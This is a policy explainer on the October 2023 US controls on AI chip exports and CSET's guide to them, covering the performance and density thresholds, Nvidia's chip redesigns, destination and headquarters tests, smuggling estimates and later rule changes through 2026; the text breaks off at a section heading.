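# CSET's "A Bigger Yard, A Higher Fence" and the October 2023 US controls on AI chip exports

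## The explainer and the rule it set out to explain

In October 2022, the United States began restricting sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. A second rule, issued on October 17, 2023, and effective November 17, extended the restrictions to more chips and more countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, issued both rules. *A Bigger Yard, A Higher Fence* is a guide to the second. Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise published it on December 4, 2023, at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University.

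"A Bigger Yard, A Higher Fence" is a blog post for which Dohmen and Feldgoise checked more than 100 chips against the new rule. They put a selection of the chips in an interactive table, with links to their sources. They warn that the table is "not a compliance tool" and tell sellers to get legal advice. For some chips they could not find the area of the silicon, so they could not calculate one of the measures the rule depends on. They left BIS's simultaneous changes to its controls on supercomputers and chipmaking machinery for a later post.

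People had reason to want a guide. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), opens with replies to public comments on the first rule, and the first complaint is that only a small group of specialists could fully understand that rule. BIS disagreed but rewrote the entry on chips to simplify the arithmetic. The new text can also mislead readers. In one reply, BIS wrote that it was keeping a limit on how fast chips exchange data, but the revised entry, eleven pages later, has no such limit. Dohmen and Feldgoise correctly report that BIS removed it.

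### The yard and the fence

The title "A Bigger Yard, A Higher Fence" plays on "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's slogan for its technology policy toward China. The yard is the set of technologies a government protects, and the fence is the controls around them. As the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained the idea, the yard should hold only a narrow set of advanced technologies with military uses, while broader trade and investment with China continue (CNAS, 2024). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, adopted the phrase as policy on October 12, 2022, five days after the first chip rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, he told an audience at Georgetown that the term had circulated at think tanks and universities for years, then added, "We are now implementing it" (Sullivan, 2022).

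The phrase is usually credited to Robert Gates, defense secretary under Presidents Bush and Obama. Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks credited him in a late 2018 essay, Al Majalla's *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*, and Sacks did so again in testimony to Congress published by DigiChina, a Stanford project. In his April 2010 *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security*, Gates called for "higher walls" around "fewer, more critical items". He recalled that in the 1980s the list of controlled technologies was so long that the CIA wasted effort tracking things "you could buy at Radio Shack". The Arms Control Association's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* gives "higher fences around fewer items" as a common description of the same reform. Gates's prepared speech contains the idea and most of the image, but it doesn't mention a yard. He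 may have used the full phrase on another occasion, or someone else may have reworded what he said.

The idea had also changed by the time Sullivan took it up. Gates wanted a list that could shrink, with items moving to a lower level of control as they became less sensitive. In the conference talk *Emily Kilcrease, Senior Fellow at CNAS, speaks to USSC's Economic Security*, Kilcrease said the original conception was that trade could continue so long as the United States stayed one to two generations ahead of China. A limit of that kind rises as the technology improves. Sullivan abandoned this approach in September 2022, when he said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large a lead as possible". If the aim is the largest possible lead, there is no obvious reason ever to raise a limit, and a fixed limit covers more of the market each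 year as ordinary products get faster, even if BIS does nothing.

BIS extended its controls to more chips, which are the "bigger yard" in Dohmen and Feldgoise's title, and to more destinations, which are the "higher fence." Critics had expected the controls to grow. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes their fear that the yard would "inevitably expand" as China's abilities changed or Washington's goals widened. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, goes further in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*. He argues that the yard was never small, because the technologies that officials called critical, from semiconductors to biotechnology and green energy, covered entire supply chains. Dohmen and Feldgoise stay out of that argument and concentrate on what the rule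 requires.

### What a license requirement does

A license requirement allows a company to make a sale if BIS approves its application. The result depends heavily on the review policy BIS has set for that kind of sale. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the license by default, and the applicant has to persuade them otherwise. Under a presumption of approval, they grant it by default, while case-by-case review has no default. For a chip company, a presumption of denial comes close to closing the market, while a presumption of approval means paperwork and delay.

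The first chip rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), applied a presumption of denial to most sales of the listed items to China. But BIS reviewed case by case the sales of chipmaking items to factories in China whose owners have their headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries. The October 2023 rule added a presumption of approval for many sales outside China. A license exception, by contrast, lets a seller go ahead without an ordinary license if the sale meets conditions that BIS has set in advance.

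Washington's earlier export controls on China had mostly targeted named companies. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts how the first Trump administration restricted exports to firms such as the telecommunications company Huawei. The October 2022 rule covered the whole country. BIS defended the change by pointing to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of turning civilian technology to military use. If an exporter cannot tell which customer will pass a chip to the army, a list of forbidden customers will always be incomplete, so BIS concluded that it had to control the chip instead.

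Asian factories make most of the world's chips, so US controls would matter much less if they applied only to goods leaving US ports. The foreign direct product rule closes most of that gap by extending the controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. It covers many goods because American firms are hard to avoid in this industry. Synopsys and Cadence lead the market for chip design software, and Applied Materials and Lam Research are among the main makers of the machines that process silicon wafers.

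The rule has several versions, each with its own conditions, and the October 2022 rule added two, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers. BIS describes how to apply them as a series of questions. For an AI chip that a factory in Taiwan makes for a buyer in Shanghai, the questions are whether US software or equipment of the listed kinds went into it, whether it is powerful enough to fall under the chip controls, and whether it is going to a destination that the rule covers. If any answer is no, that version of the rule does not apply. If every answer is yes, the chip needs a US license even though it never enters the United States. A foreign-made product can also fall under US rules because it contains more than a set share of US content. If neither route applies, the product is not subject to the US license requirements.

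### Why chips

An AI system needs data, algorithms and computing power. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and send across a border, but computing power depends on chips, which are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to make a general case for governing AI through hardware. The paper came out in February 2024, after both rules, so BIS did not work from it, but it gives the clearest account of why chips were an attractive target for controls.

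They name four properties. Large-scale AI computing is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialized chips in a datacenter that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable because a government can keep a buyer from getting chips, whereas it cannot keep people from reading a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, so regulators can write numerical rules. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few firms dominating the key steps, such as chip design, fabrication and the most advanced lithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon), so a government with influence over those firms can also influence their customers.

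BIS wanted that influence for military reasons. In the October 2022 rule, it wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and planning, to run autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare, and to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited surveillance and human rights abuses. A year later, BIS shifted its emphasis to "frontier" AI models, the largest and most capable ones. The possible uses it listed included unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, missile guidance and cyberattacks.

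The controls don't fully fit this aim, because limits on computing power work best against AI that needs a lot of it, and many military uses may not. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this, giving specialized military AI as an example of a small-scale use that could pose major risks and that calls for other approaches. A public comment to BIS similarly objected that China's weapons rely mainly on older chips that China makes itself. BIS replied that this might be true of certain systems, but that advanced chips were critical for the most advanced ones, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers that help design them. That is a fair answer about supercomputers, but for frontier models the case for controls rests on a forecast that the largest general-purpose systems will matter in war. Triolo objects that no military has yet gained a decisive new capability from such a system,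 but even if that is true, a government that waited for proof would be trying to control chips its rival already had.

### The October 2022 test and how Nvidia designed around it

BIS wrote its first test in two numbers, and a chip had to reach both before the license requirement applied.

The first number measures computing performance. It is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation (how many binary digits its numbers have). Chips can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length puts long and short numbers on one scale. The threshold was 4,800. In BIS's example, a chip reaches it with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits (600 × 8 = 4,800) or 300 trillion at 16 bits (300 × 16 = 4,800). If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

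The second threshold was an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, excluding certain memory chips. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging intermediate results. BIS was therefore targeting chips that were both powerful and good at working in large groups.

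Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers wanted, had two flagship products that met both conditions, the A100 and the newer H100. By Nvidia's published specifications, the A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second. Its score is 4 percent over the performance threshold and its data rate is exactly at the interconnect threshold, which suggests that BIS set the thresholds with that chip in mind. Nvidia then made two versions for China, the A800 and the H800, with the same performance on AI work but a slower interconnect.

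| Chip | Performance score (threshold 4,800) | Interconnect, gigabytes per second (threshold 600) | License needed for China under the October 2022 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 300 or 400 | No |

The interconnect speeds of the two Chinese versions come from CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, which puts the H800 at 300. The more common figure is 400, but both are well below the interconnect threshold. The H800, in the bottom row, scored more than three times the performance threshold and more than three times as high as the A100, yet Nvidia could sell it to China without a license while the A100 needed one. Because the rule applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, a chip with a low enough interconnect speed was exempt no matter how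 much computing power it had.

The slower interconnect made no difference to a Chinese buyer using a single chip. In a large group, chips spend more time waiting for data, though engineers can recover some of that time by arranging the work so that less data has to move. BIS judged the loss to be small, writing in October 2023 that it had learned of additional chips that could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the ones it already controlled. It attributed this finding to open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community. It gave no measurements, but the arithmetic in the table makes the finding easy to believe. BIS did not name Nvidia in the passage. CSET makes that connection, and says plainly that Nvidia had acted within the law.

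CSIS also describes a weakness unrelated to these two products. A manufacturer could understate a chip's interconnect speed, or sell a chip with a "configurable" speed that the buyer raised later. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, saw the redesigns as a provocation. She told the Reagan National Defense Forum that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line in a way that still enabled AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." BIS had taken a year to control the redesigned chips. Her threat does not solve the basic problem with numerical limits, which is that companies can see them and design around them.

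In the October 2023 rule, BIS dropped the interconnect limit and judged chips by their performance, their performance relative to chip area, and whether the maker meant them for datacenters. It also extended the controls to dozens more countries and gave foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, a new warning sign to look for. Dohmen and Feldgoise explain the rule by asking whether a chip is controlled, whether a particular sale of a controlled chip needs a license given where the chip is going and who owns the buyer, and what a foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC must check before making a chip designed by a Chinese company.

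## Is the chip controlled? Performance, density and datacenter use

To find out whether the October 2023 rule covers a chip, a seller calculates the chip's performance and performance density from its specifications, then checks whether the maker intended it for datacenters. Depending on the results, the chip may need a regular license, which BIS normally refuses for buyers in China. It may instead qualify for Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), a license exception that requires 25 days' notice to BIS when the buyer is in China. Or it may be uncontrolled, though the seller still has to check other rules, such as BIS's list of restricted companies.

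### Total processing performance

Total processing performance (TPP) is a more exactly defined version of the performance score in the October 2022 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets out the arithmetic in technical notes to entry 3A090 of its control list, the entry for advanced chips. An AI chip spends most of its effort on one small step: it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. BIS calls the peak rate of these steps, in trillions per second, "MacTOPS", and defines TPP as:

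TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure on the datasheet. The bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the seller adds up their scores, and the highest score across bit lengths still counts.

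Datasheets can still mislead. Nvidia advertises its H200 at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but the chip reaches that speed only on "sparse" data, where it can skip a regular pattern of zeros. BIS uses the speed on dense data, where the chip skips nothing, and that is half as high, at 989.5 trillion. The H200's TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, because the chip does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long.

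BIS uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims, so nobody has to run the chip to classify it. This makes the test easy to apply and predictable, but the result depends on the manufacturer's own figures and describes a theoretical peak that real workloads seldom reach.

### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. The area includes only dies with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which factories typically use in manufacturing processes of 16 nanometers and below. A designer therefore cannot lower a chip's density by adding a cheap die made with an older process.

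CSET reports two clarifications that Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, gave at a briefing in November 2023. The whole area of a qualifying die counts toward the density calculation, including the caches that hold data close to the processing units. Separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sit beside the logic and feed it data, do not count. This follows from the definition, since HBM is not logic. It also makes practical sense, because otherwise a designer could lower a chip's density by adding memory, which would make the chip better at AI.

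The H200's logic die measures about 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of 15,832 ÷ 814, or 19.4.

CSET says that if several chips share a circuit board, the seller has to calculate both numbers for the whole board. Otherwise a maker could split one powerful processor into several weak ones and mount them side by side. Two chips with a TPP of 2,500 each make a board with a TPP of 5,000. CSET bases this on the definition of "integrated circuit" in the export regulations, which is broad enough to include several packages bonded to one board. In a reply to a public comment, however, BIS wrote that entry 3A090 controls items by "the performance of a single chip". The two statements are compatible if a board of bonded chips counts as one chip, but that leaves it unclear how to treat chips in separate modules that plug into a shared board.

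### Datacenter use and the table of outcomes

The last question is whether the chip is "designed or marketed" for datacenters. CSET says BIS and lawyers will look for features that only a datacenter needs, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and will check what the maker says in press releases and datasheets. Either kind of evidence is enough to meet this test.

| Type of chip | TPP | Performance density | Outcome |
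|---|---|---|---|
| Datacenter | 4,800 or more | Any | Regular license |
| Datacenter | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Regular license |
| Datacenter | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | NAC |
| Datacenter | 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | NAC |
| Datacenter | Anything else | Anything else | Not controlled |
| Other | 4,800 or more | Any | NAC |
| Other | Under 4,800 | Any | Not controlled |

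Four Nvidia products show how this works. The speeds are Nvidia's, for dense data at 16 bits, and the areas are approximate.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Logic area, mm² | Density | Datacenter chip | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes | Regular license |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes | Regular license |
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | No | NAC |
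| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Yes | Not controlled |

The A800 now needed a regular license on its TPP alone, because BIS had dropped the interconnect limit that Nvidia designed it around.

### Why density, and why gaming chips get lighter treatment

BIS added density to stop buyers from getting around the rule by combining many smaller datacenter chips to match a restricted one. If an H200 were cut into eight equal pieces, each would have a TPP of only 1,979, far below the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have an eighth of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would still need a regular license. With ten pieces, the density test would no longer apply, because each would have a TPP of 1,583, below the floor of 1,600.

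According to CSET, density also serves to separate new chips from old ones. CSET infers that officials probably wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600 but saw that this would also catch gaming cards and discontinued datacenter chips. The paper hedges this inference with "may have worried" and "likely sought", and it fits the numbers well. Nvidia's V100, a datacenter chip from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 and a die area of 815 square millimeters. A plain limit of 1,600 would have covered it, but the actual rule does not because the chip's density is only about 2.5.

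BIS said it treated gaming chips more lightly to keep the broader controls from covering more and more ordinary products as they improved, and it asked the public how to draw the line more precisely. CSET adds that BIS wanted to go easier on chips that buyers could not easily use in datacenters to train large AI systems. The RTX 4090's raw computing power hardly justifies the lighter treatment, since its TPP is higher than the A800's. But it has only 24 gigabytes of memory, against 80 on the A800, and it lacks the fast direct link that lets datacenter chips work in large groups. Interconnect speed thus became relevant again as evidence of what a chip is for, even though BIS had dropped it as a numerical criterion.

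The TPP threshold of 4,800 is also fixed, so the exemption will cover fewer gaming chips as they get faster. Nvidia responded by making a less powerful version of the RTX 4090 for Chinese customers. This version, the RTX 4090D, has about 11 percent fewer of the units that do AI arithmetic, which brings its TPP to about 4,700.

### The H20

The H20 falls into a gap in the table of outcomes. A datacenter chip with a TPP just under 2,400 is controlled only if its density is at least 3.2, so it is uncontrolled if its logic covers more than about 750 square millimeters (2,400 ÷ 3.2). Chipmaking machines cannot print a single die much larger than 850 square millimeters, so a one-die chip at that level of performance is uncontrolled only if its logic area is between about 750 and 850 square millimeters. The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimeter die as the H100 and H200, with about 85 percent of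 the computing power disabled. At its TPP of 2,368, any area above 740 square millimeters is enough to leave it uncontrolled.

A second gap, for chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density below 1.6, is much harder to use. A chip in this gap needs at least 1,500 square millimeters of logic, which means paying for two or more very large dies to get the performance of a small one.

On paper, the H20 looks like a slightly better V100. But density indicates a chip's age only if its designers use the silicon fully, and Nvidia had a good reason not to. BIS also did not measure memory, which Nvidia left intact. The H20 can read its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the standard H100, and it has 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80.

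Memory speed matters most when a company runs a finished model for users (inference). A language model writes its answer in small pieces, and for each piece the chip has to read nearly all of the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read through it about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 could be the faster chip for a single user, despite having 15 percent of the H100's TPP. With many users at once, the chip can share each reading among them, and computing power becomes the bottleneck again. The H20 was therefore a good substitute for much of the work of serving large models, but a poor one for training them. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies that bought it.

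BIS had aimed its test at training, and there it partly succeeded, because the H20, the best chip that Nvidia could freely sell to China for training, was far weaker than the H800 had been. But BIS had also written that it was worried about the "development and deployment" of AI models, and the test did not measure what matters for deployment.

In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Unlike the 2023 controls, the requirement was not based on TPP or density, and the government told Nvidia about it directly instead of changing the public table of thresholds.

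The government reversed course within months. Nvidia said in July that officials had assured it of licenses, and according to TrendForce, a market research firm, the government had granted them by the company's November earnings call. VectorShift's summary of the same call puts H20 sales for the quarter at only about $50 million and says large orders never materialized because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, put total revenue for the quarter at $57 billion in *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), so the H20 accounted for less than 0.1% of it.

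### Server processors

The test also caught chips that BIS probably never meant to control. CSET's later analysis of more than 900 AI chip products included CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. It found that three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 chip might need a regular license for China, and that 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to qualify for NAC. Entry 3A090 lists graphics processors and several other types of chip as examples but omits CPUs, which BIS names in a separate, broader control. CSET thinks the omission suggests that BIS either did not want to control CPUs or did not expect them to reach the thresholds for years.

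The October 2023 controls extended to CPUs because designers had started to build units for AI arithmetic into them. Some companies prefer to run models on the CPU because moving data between a CPU and a separate AI chip takes time, and code that uses both is harder to write. Alibaba's cloud division advertised Intel's fifth-generation Xeons for this purpose.

Intel rarely publishes operations per second for its CPUs, so CSET calculated them by multiplying the operations each core performs per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. The clock speed used can determine whether a chip is controlled. Intel's Xeon 8592+ has 64 cores, each able to perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, on roughly 1,500 square millimeters of silicon. At 2.9 gigahertz, the speed it can reach with all cores busy, its TPP is about 3,040 and its density about 2, so it is controlled but qualifies for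 NAC. At its guaranteed base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, its TPP is about 1,990 and its density 1.3, so it is not controlled. BIS had told sellers to use the theoretical maximum, which suggests using the higher speed, but CSET noted that the agency had given no specific guidance for CPUs and asked it to set a standard.

CSET saw drawbacks both to exempting these CPUs and to controlling them. If Chinese companies could buy them freely, they could run models on them and save their scarce AI chips for training. If BIS kept the controls, Intel could probably turn off the AI units for the Chinese market, as it had done with another feature in 2021, but Chinese customers would have one more reason to switch to domestic processors. Intel had a lot to lose, since 27 percent of its 2023 revenue came from China.

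### The January 2026 rule and the H200

President Trump announced after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect on January 15, 2026, with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The H200 still needs a license, but BIS now considers applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

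The memory limit closes the gap that the H20 had exposed, but it is set far above the H20's level. BIS names two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. By the makers' specifications, the H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. AMD's chip is so close to the TPP limit that BIS very likely set the limit to include it, much as it had based the 2022 thresholds on the A100. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is well over the limit. Even so, the H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20, for which the government had required a license nine months earlier.

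BIS attached conditions to the offer:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and shipments of it to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the number shipped to US customers.
- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay US orders or take up factory capacity needed for chips for US users.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test samples there to confirm the chip's specifications.
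- The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places.

The laboratory test addresses a weakness in the 2023 rule, under which BIS relied on the manufacturer's claimed speed. The screening of remote users is weaker because BIS depends on the Chinese buyer to do it. The policy also covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped directly from other countries. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and the US government charges a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States.

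For months, the policy produced no sales. In late August 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported the first shipments. ByteDance and Tencent took deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Nvidia forecast about $108 billion in total revenue for the quarter, assuming none from datacenter computing products in China.

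The actual figure was higher. On November 17, Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H200. She said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products but did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Washington had approved 10 Chinese companies as buyers and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. These numbers are roughly consistent, since $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

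Many more chips got as far as Hong Kong. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there in early November, as reported in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At the same assumed price, they would be worth $18 billion, so most of them cannot be part of the $2.4 billion in sales, and the estimate should be treated with some caution. The cause of the pile-up is less doubtful. Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports because it did not want to depend more heavily on American technology. In the autumn of 2026, the Chinese government was limiting the flow of H200s into China at least as much as the American government was.

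### The expectation of yearly updates

At the end of 2023, CSET wrote that the Biden administration believed the pace of AI would make annual updates necessary. In the rule itself, BIS had said only that it would review the controls "on a regular basis" and that their numerical limits might need reevaluation over time.

One change a year was about the right count, or even low. After the October 2023 rule, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, a license requirement for the H20 was introduced and then dropped in 2025, and the H200 policy followed in January 2026. But annual updates were meant to keep the limits in step with the technology, and the H20 shows how slowly that worked. Nvidia designed the chip around thresholds published in October 2023, and the government didn't require a license for it until April 2025. The January 2026 rule then kept the 2023 thresholds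 but created a way to export much more powerful chips that exceed them. It followed a presidential summit and, according to AsiaOne's November 18 report, months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time.

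## Does this sale need a license? Destination, owner and rented computing

Not every sale of a controlled chip needs a license. The seller has to check the destination's country group and where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, and then how BIS treats license applications for that kind of sale.

### Country groups and headquarters

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and a country can be in more than one. Group D:5 holds the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. D:1 holds countries that BIS restricts for national security reasons, and D:4 holds those that raise missile technology concerns. Friendly countries are in A:5 and A:6.

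The October 2022 rule covered only China and Macau. A year later, BIS extended the chip controls to every country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. By CSET's count, this added 43 countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, for a total of 44 countries and Macau. The exception left out Israel, which is in D:4 and A:6, and Cyprus, which is in D:5 and A:6. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to the same destinations, so the controls applied to a chip made in Taiwan with US equipment whether it was shipped to Riyadh or Shanghai.

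BIS wanted to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries, and it was especially worried about countries with "AI commercial and research ties" to China. CSET found that, among the 43 added countries, Chinese researchers most often co-wrote AI papers with colleagues in Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. But joint papers are weak evidence about trade in chips. Malaysia and Singapore, which the US government later considered high-risk, were not among the 43.

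A test based only on destination would have been easy to get around, because Alibaba could have had a subsidiary in Germany buy the chips. BIS therefore added a headquarters test. A seller needs a license for any destination if it knows that a party to the sale, or that party's ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The parties include the purchaser, the end user and any intermediary that receives the goods. CSET notes that BIS had never before used a buyer's headquarters to prevent circumvention. BIS said it wanted to keep Chinese companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to continue training their models.

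CSET works through these cases:

| Chip | Buyer | License needed in late 2023? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Any company in China | Yes | Refusal |
| H100 | Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Refusal |
| H100 | Subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French firm, in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Approval |
| H100 | Tencent subsidiary in Germany | Yes | Case-by-case review |
| RTX 4090 | Any company in China | No, if the NAC exception applies | 25 days' notice to BIS |
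| RTX 4090 | Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam | No, under the NAC exception | Sale can go ahead without notice |

A German company buying H100s for its own use in Germany would have needed no license. Tencent's German subsidiary would need one and could now expect to be refused, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on the H200 kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China.

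CSET calls the process for selling an RTX 4090 to China an "expedited license" and says that the review standard is unknown. The rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes it a license exception, called NAC. The seller gives BIS 25 days' notice, and BIS then either lets the sale go ahead or tells the seller to apply for a license. This is close enough to asking permission to explain CSET's term. The notice requirement also depends on where the chip is going, so a Chinese company buying gaming chips for its Beijing office triggered it, but not one buying them for an office in Vietnam.

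### Chips shipped through third countries

Smugglers can defeat the destination test by shipping chips to an unrestricted country and then moving them on. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, believes this happens on a very large scale. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts is enough for 750,000 to 1 million chips.

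They reach this conclusion partly by comparing the number of chips leaving factories with the number in known datacenters outside China. Far more chips leave the factories than those datacenters account for. The method's weakness is that chips in any datacenter the firm has missed look smuggled, and outsiders cannot check the firm's private data.

Public trade statistics provide evidence that Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries. Taiwan records the country to which it ships goods, while China records the country where they were made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. The value of servers that China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records as exports to China.

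That gap alone proves little because, as Nanos and colleagues acknowledge, mismatches in trade data are normal and the customs category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Their stronger evidence is the average price implied by the figures for Indonesia and Malaysia, $350,000 to $450,000 per server, which is far too high for ordinary machines. They estimate that the public statistics show at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026.

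At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips. The public data for 2026 can therefore account for only a fraction of the 1.5 gigawatts, and the rest depends on earlier years and on SemiAnalysis's private sources. Customs records also do not identify the chips, so some of the servers may have contained licensed products or chips from other makers. The price evidence makes large-scale smuggling through Southeast Asia likely, but the total is much less certain. Nanos and colleagues suspect that the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, in which case stricter rules for Malaysia would leave the biggest route open.

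### The AI Diffusion Rule and the headquarters test

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to solve the problem of third countries by controlling chips worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also covered the weights, or parameters, of certain advanced AI models.

The rule divided the world into three tiers. The first was close allies, the second was every country not in the other two tiers, and the third was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. Each second-tier country had a quota. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the quota was 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 high-end chips, and a country could double it by giving the US government certain commitments. A quota limits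 diversion without anyone having to detect it, because smugglers cannot take more chips out of a country than sellers are allowed to send in, but it also limits honest buyers. Industry and US partners protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements left it unclear whether the headquarters test still applied to the most powerful chips. The test was originally in a section of the regulations on end users, but the rule had moved it, for those chips, into a different section as part of the new worldwide license requirement. After the announcement, exporters began to ask whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia still needed a license.

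The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered on May 31, 2026, a year after its announcement. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the license requirement had applied since November 17, 2023, and still did. BIS reasoned that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and so was not affected by the decision not to enforce that rule's new requirements.

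The argument is sound, since BIS had not promised to stop enforcing older rules, but an exporter reading the regulations in 2025 would have found the requirement only in a provision that BIS had largely set aside. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes "a lack of clarity" after May 2025 about which parts of the rule were still valid. BIS also told genuine datacenter operators that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had, which suggests BIS knew that some of them had read the rules differently. Companies had reason to believe for a year that there was a gap in the rules, though legally there probably wasn't.

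### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

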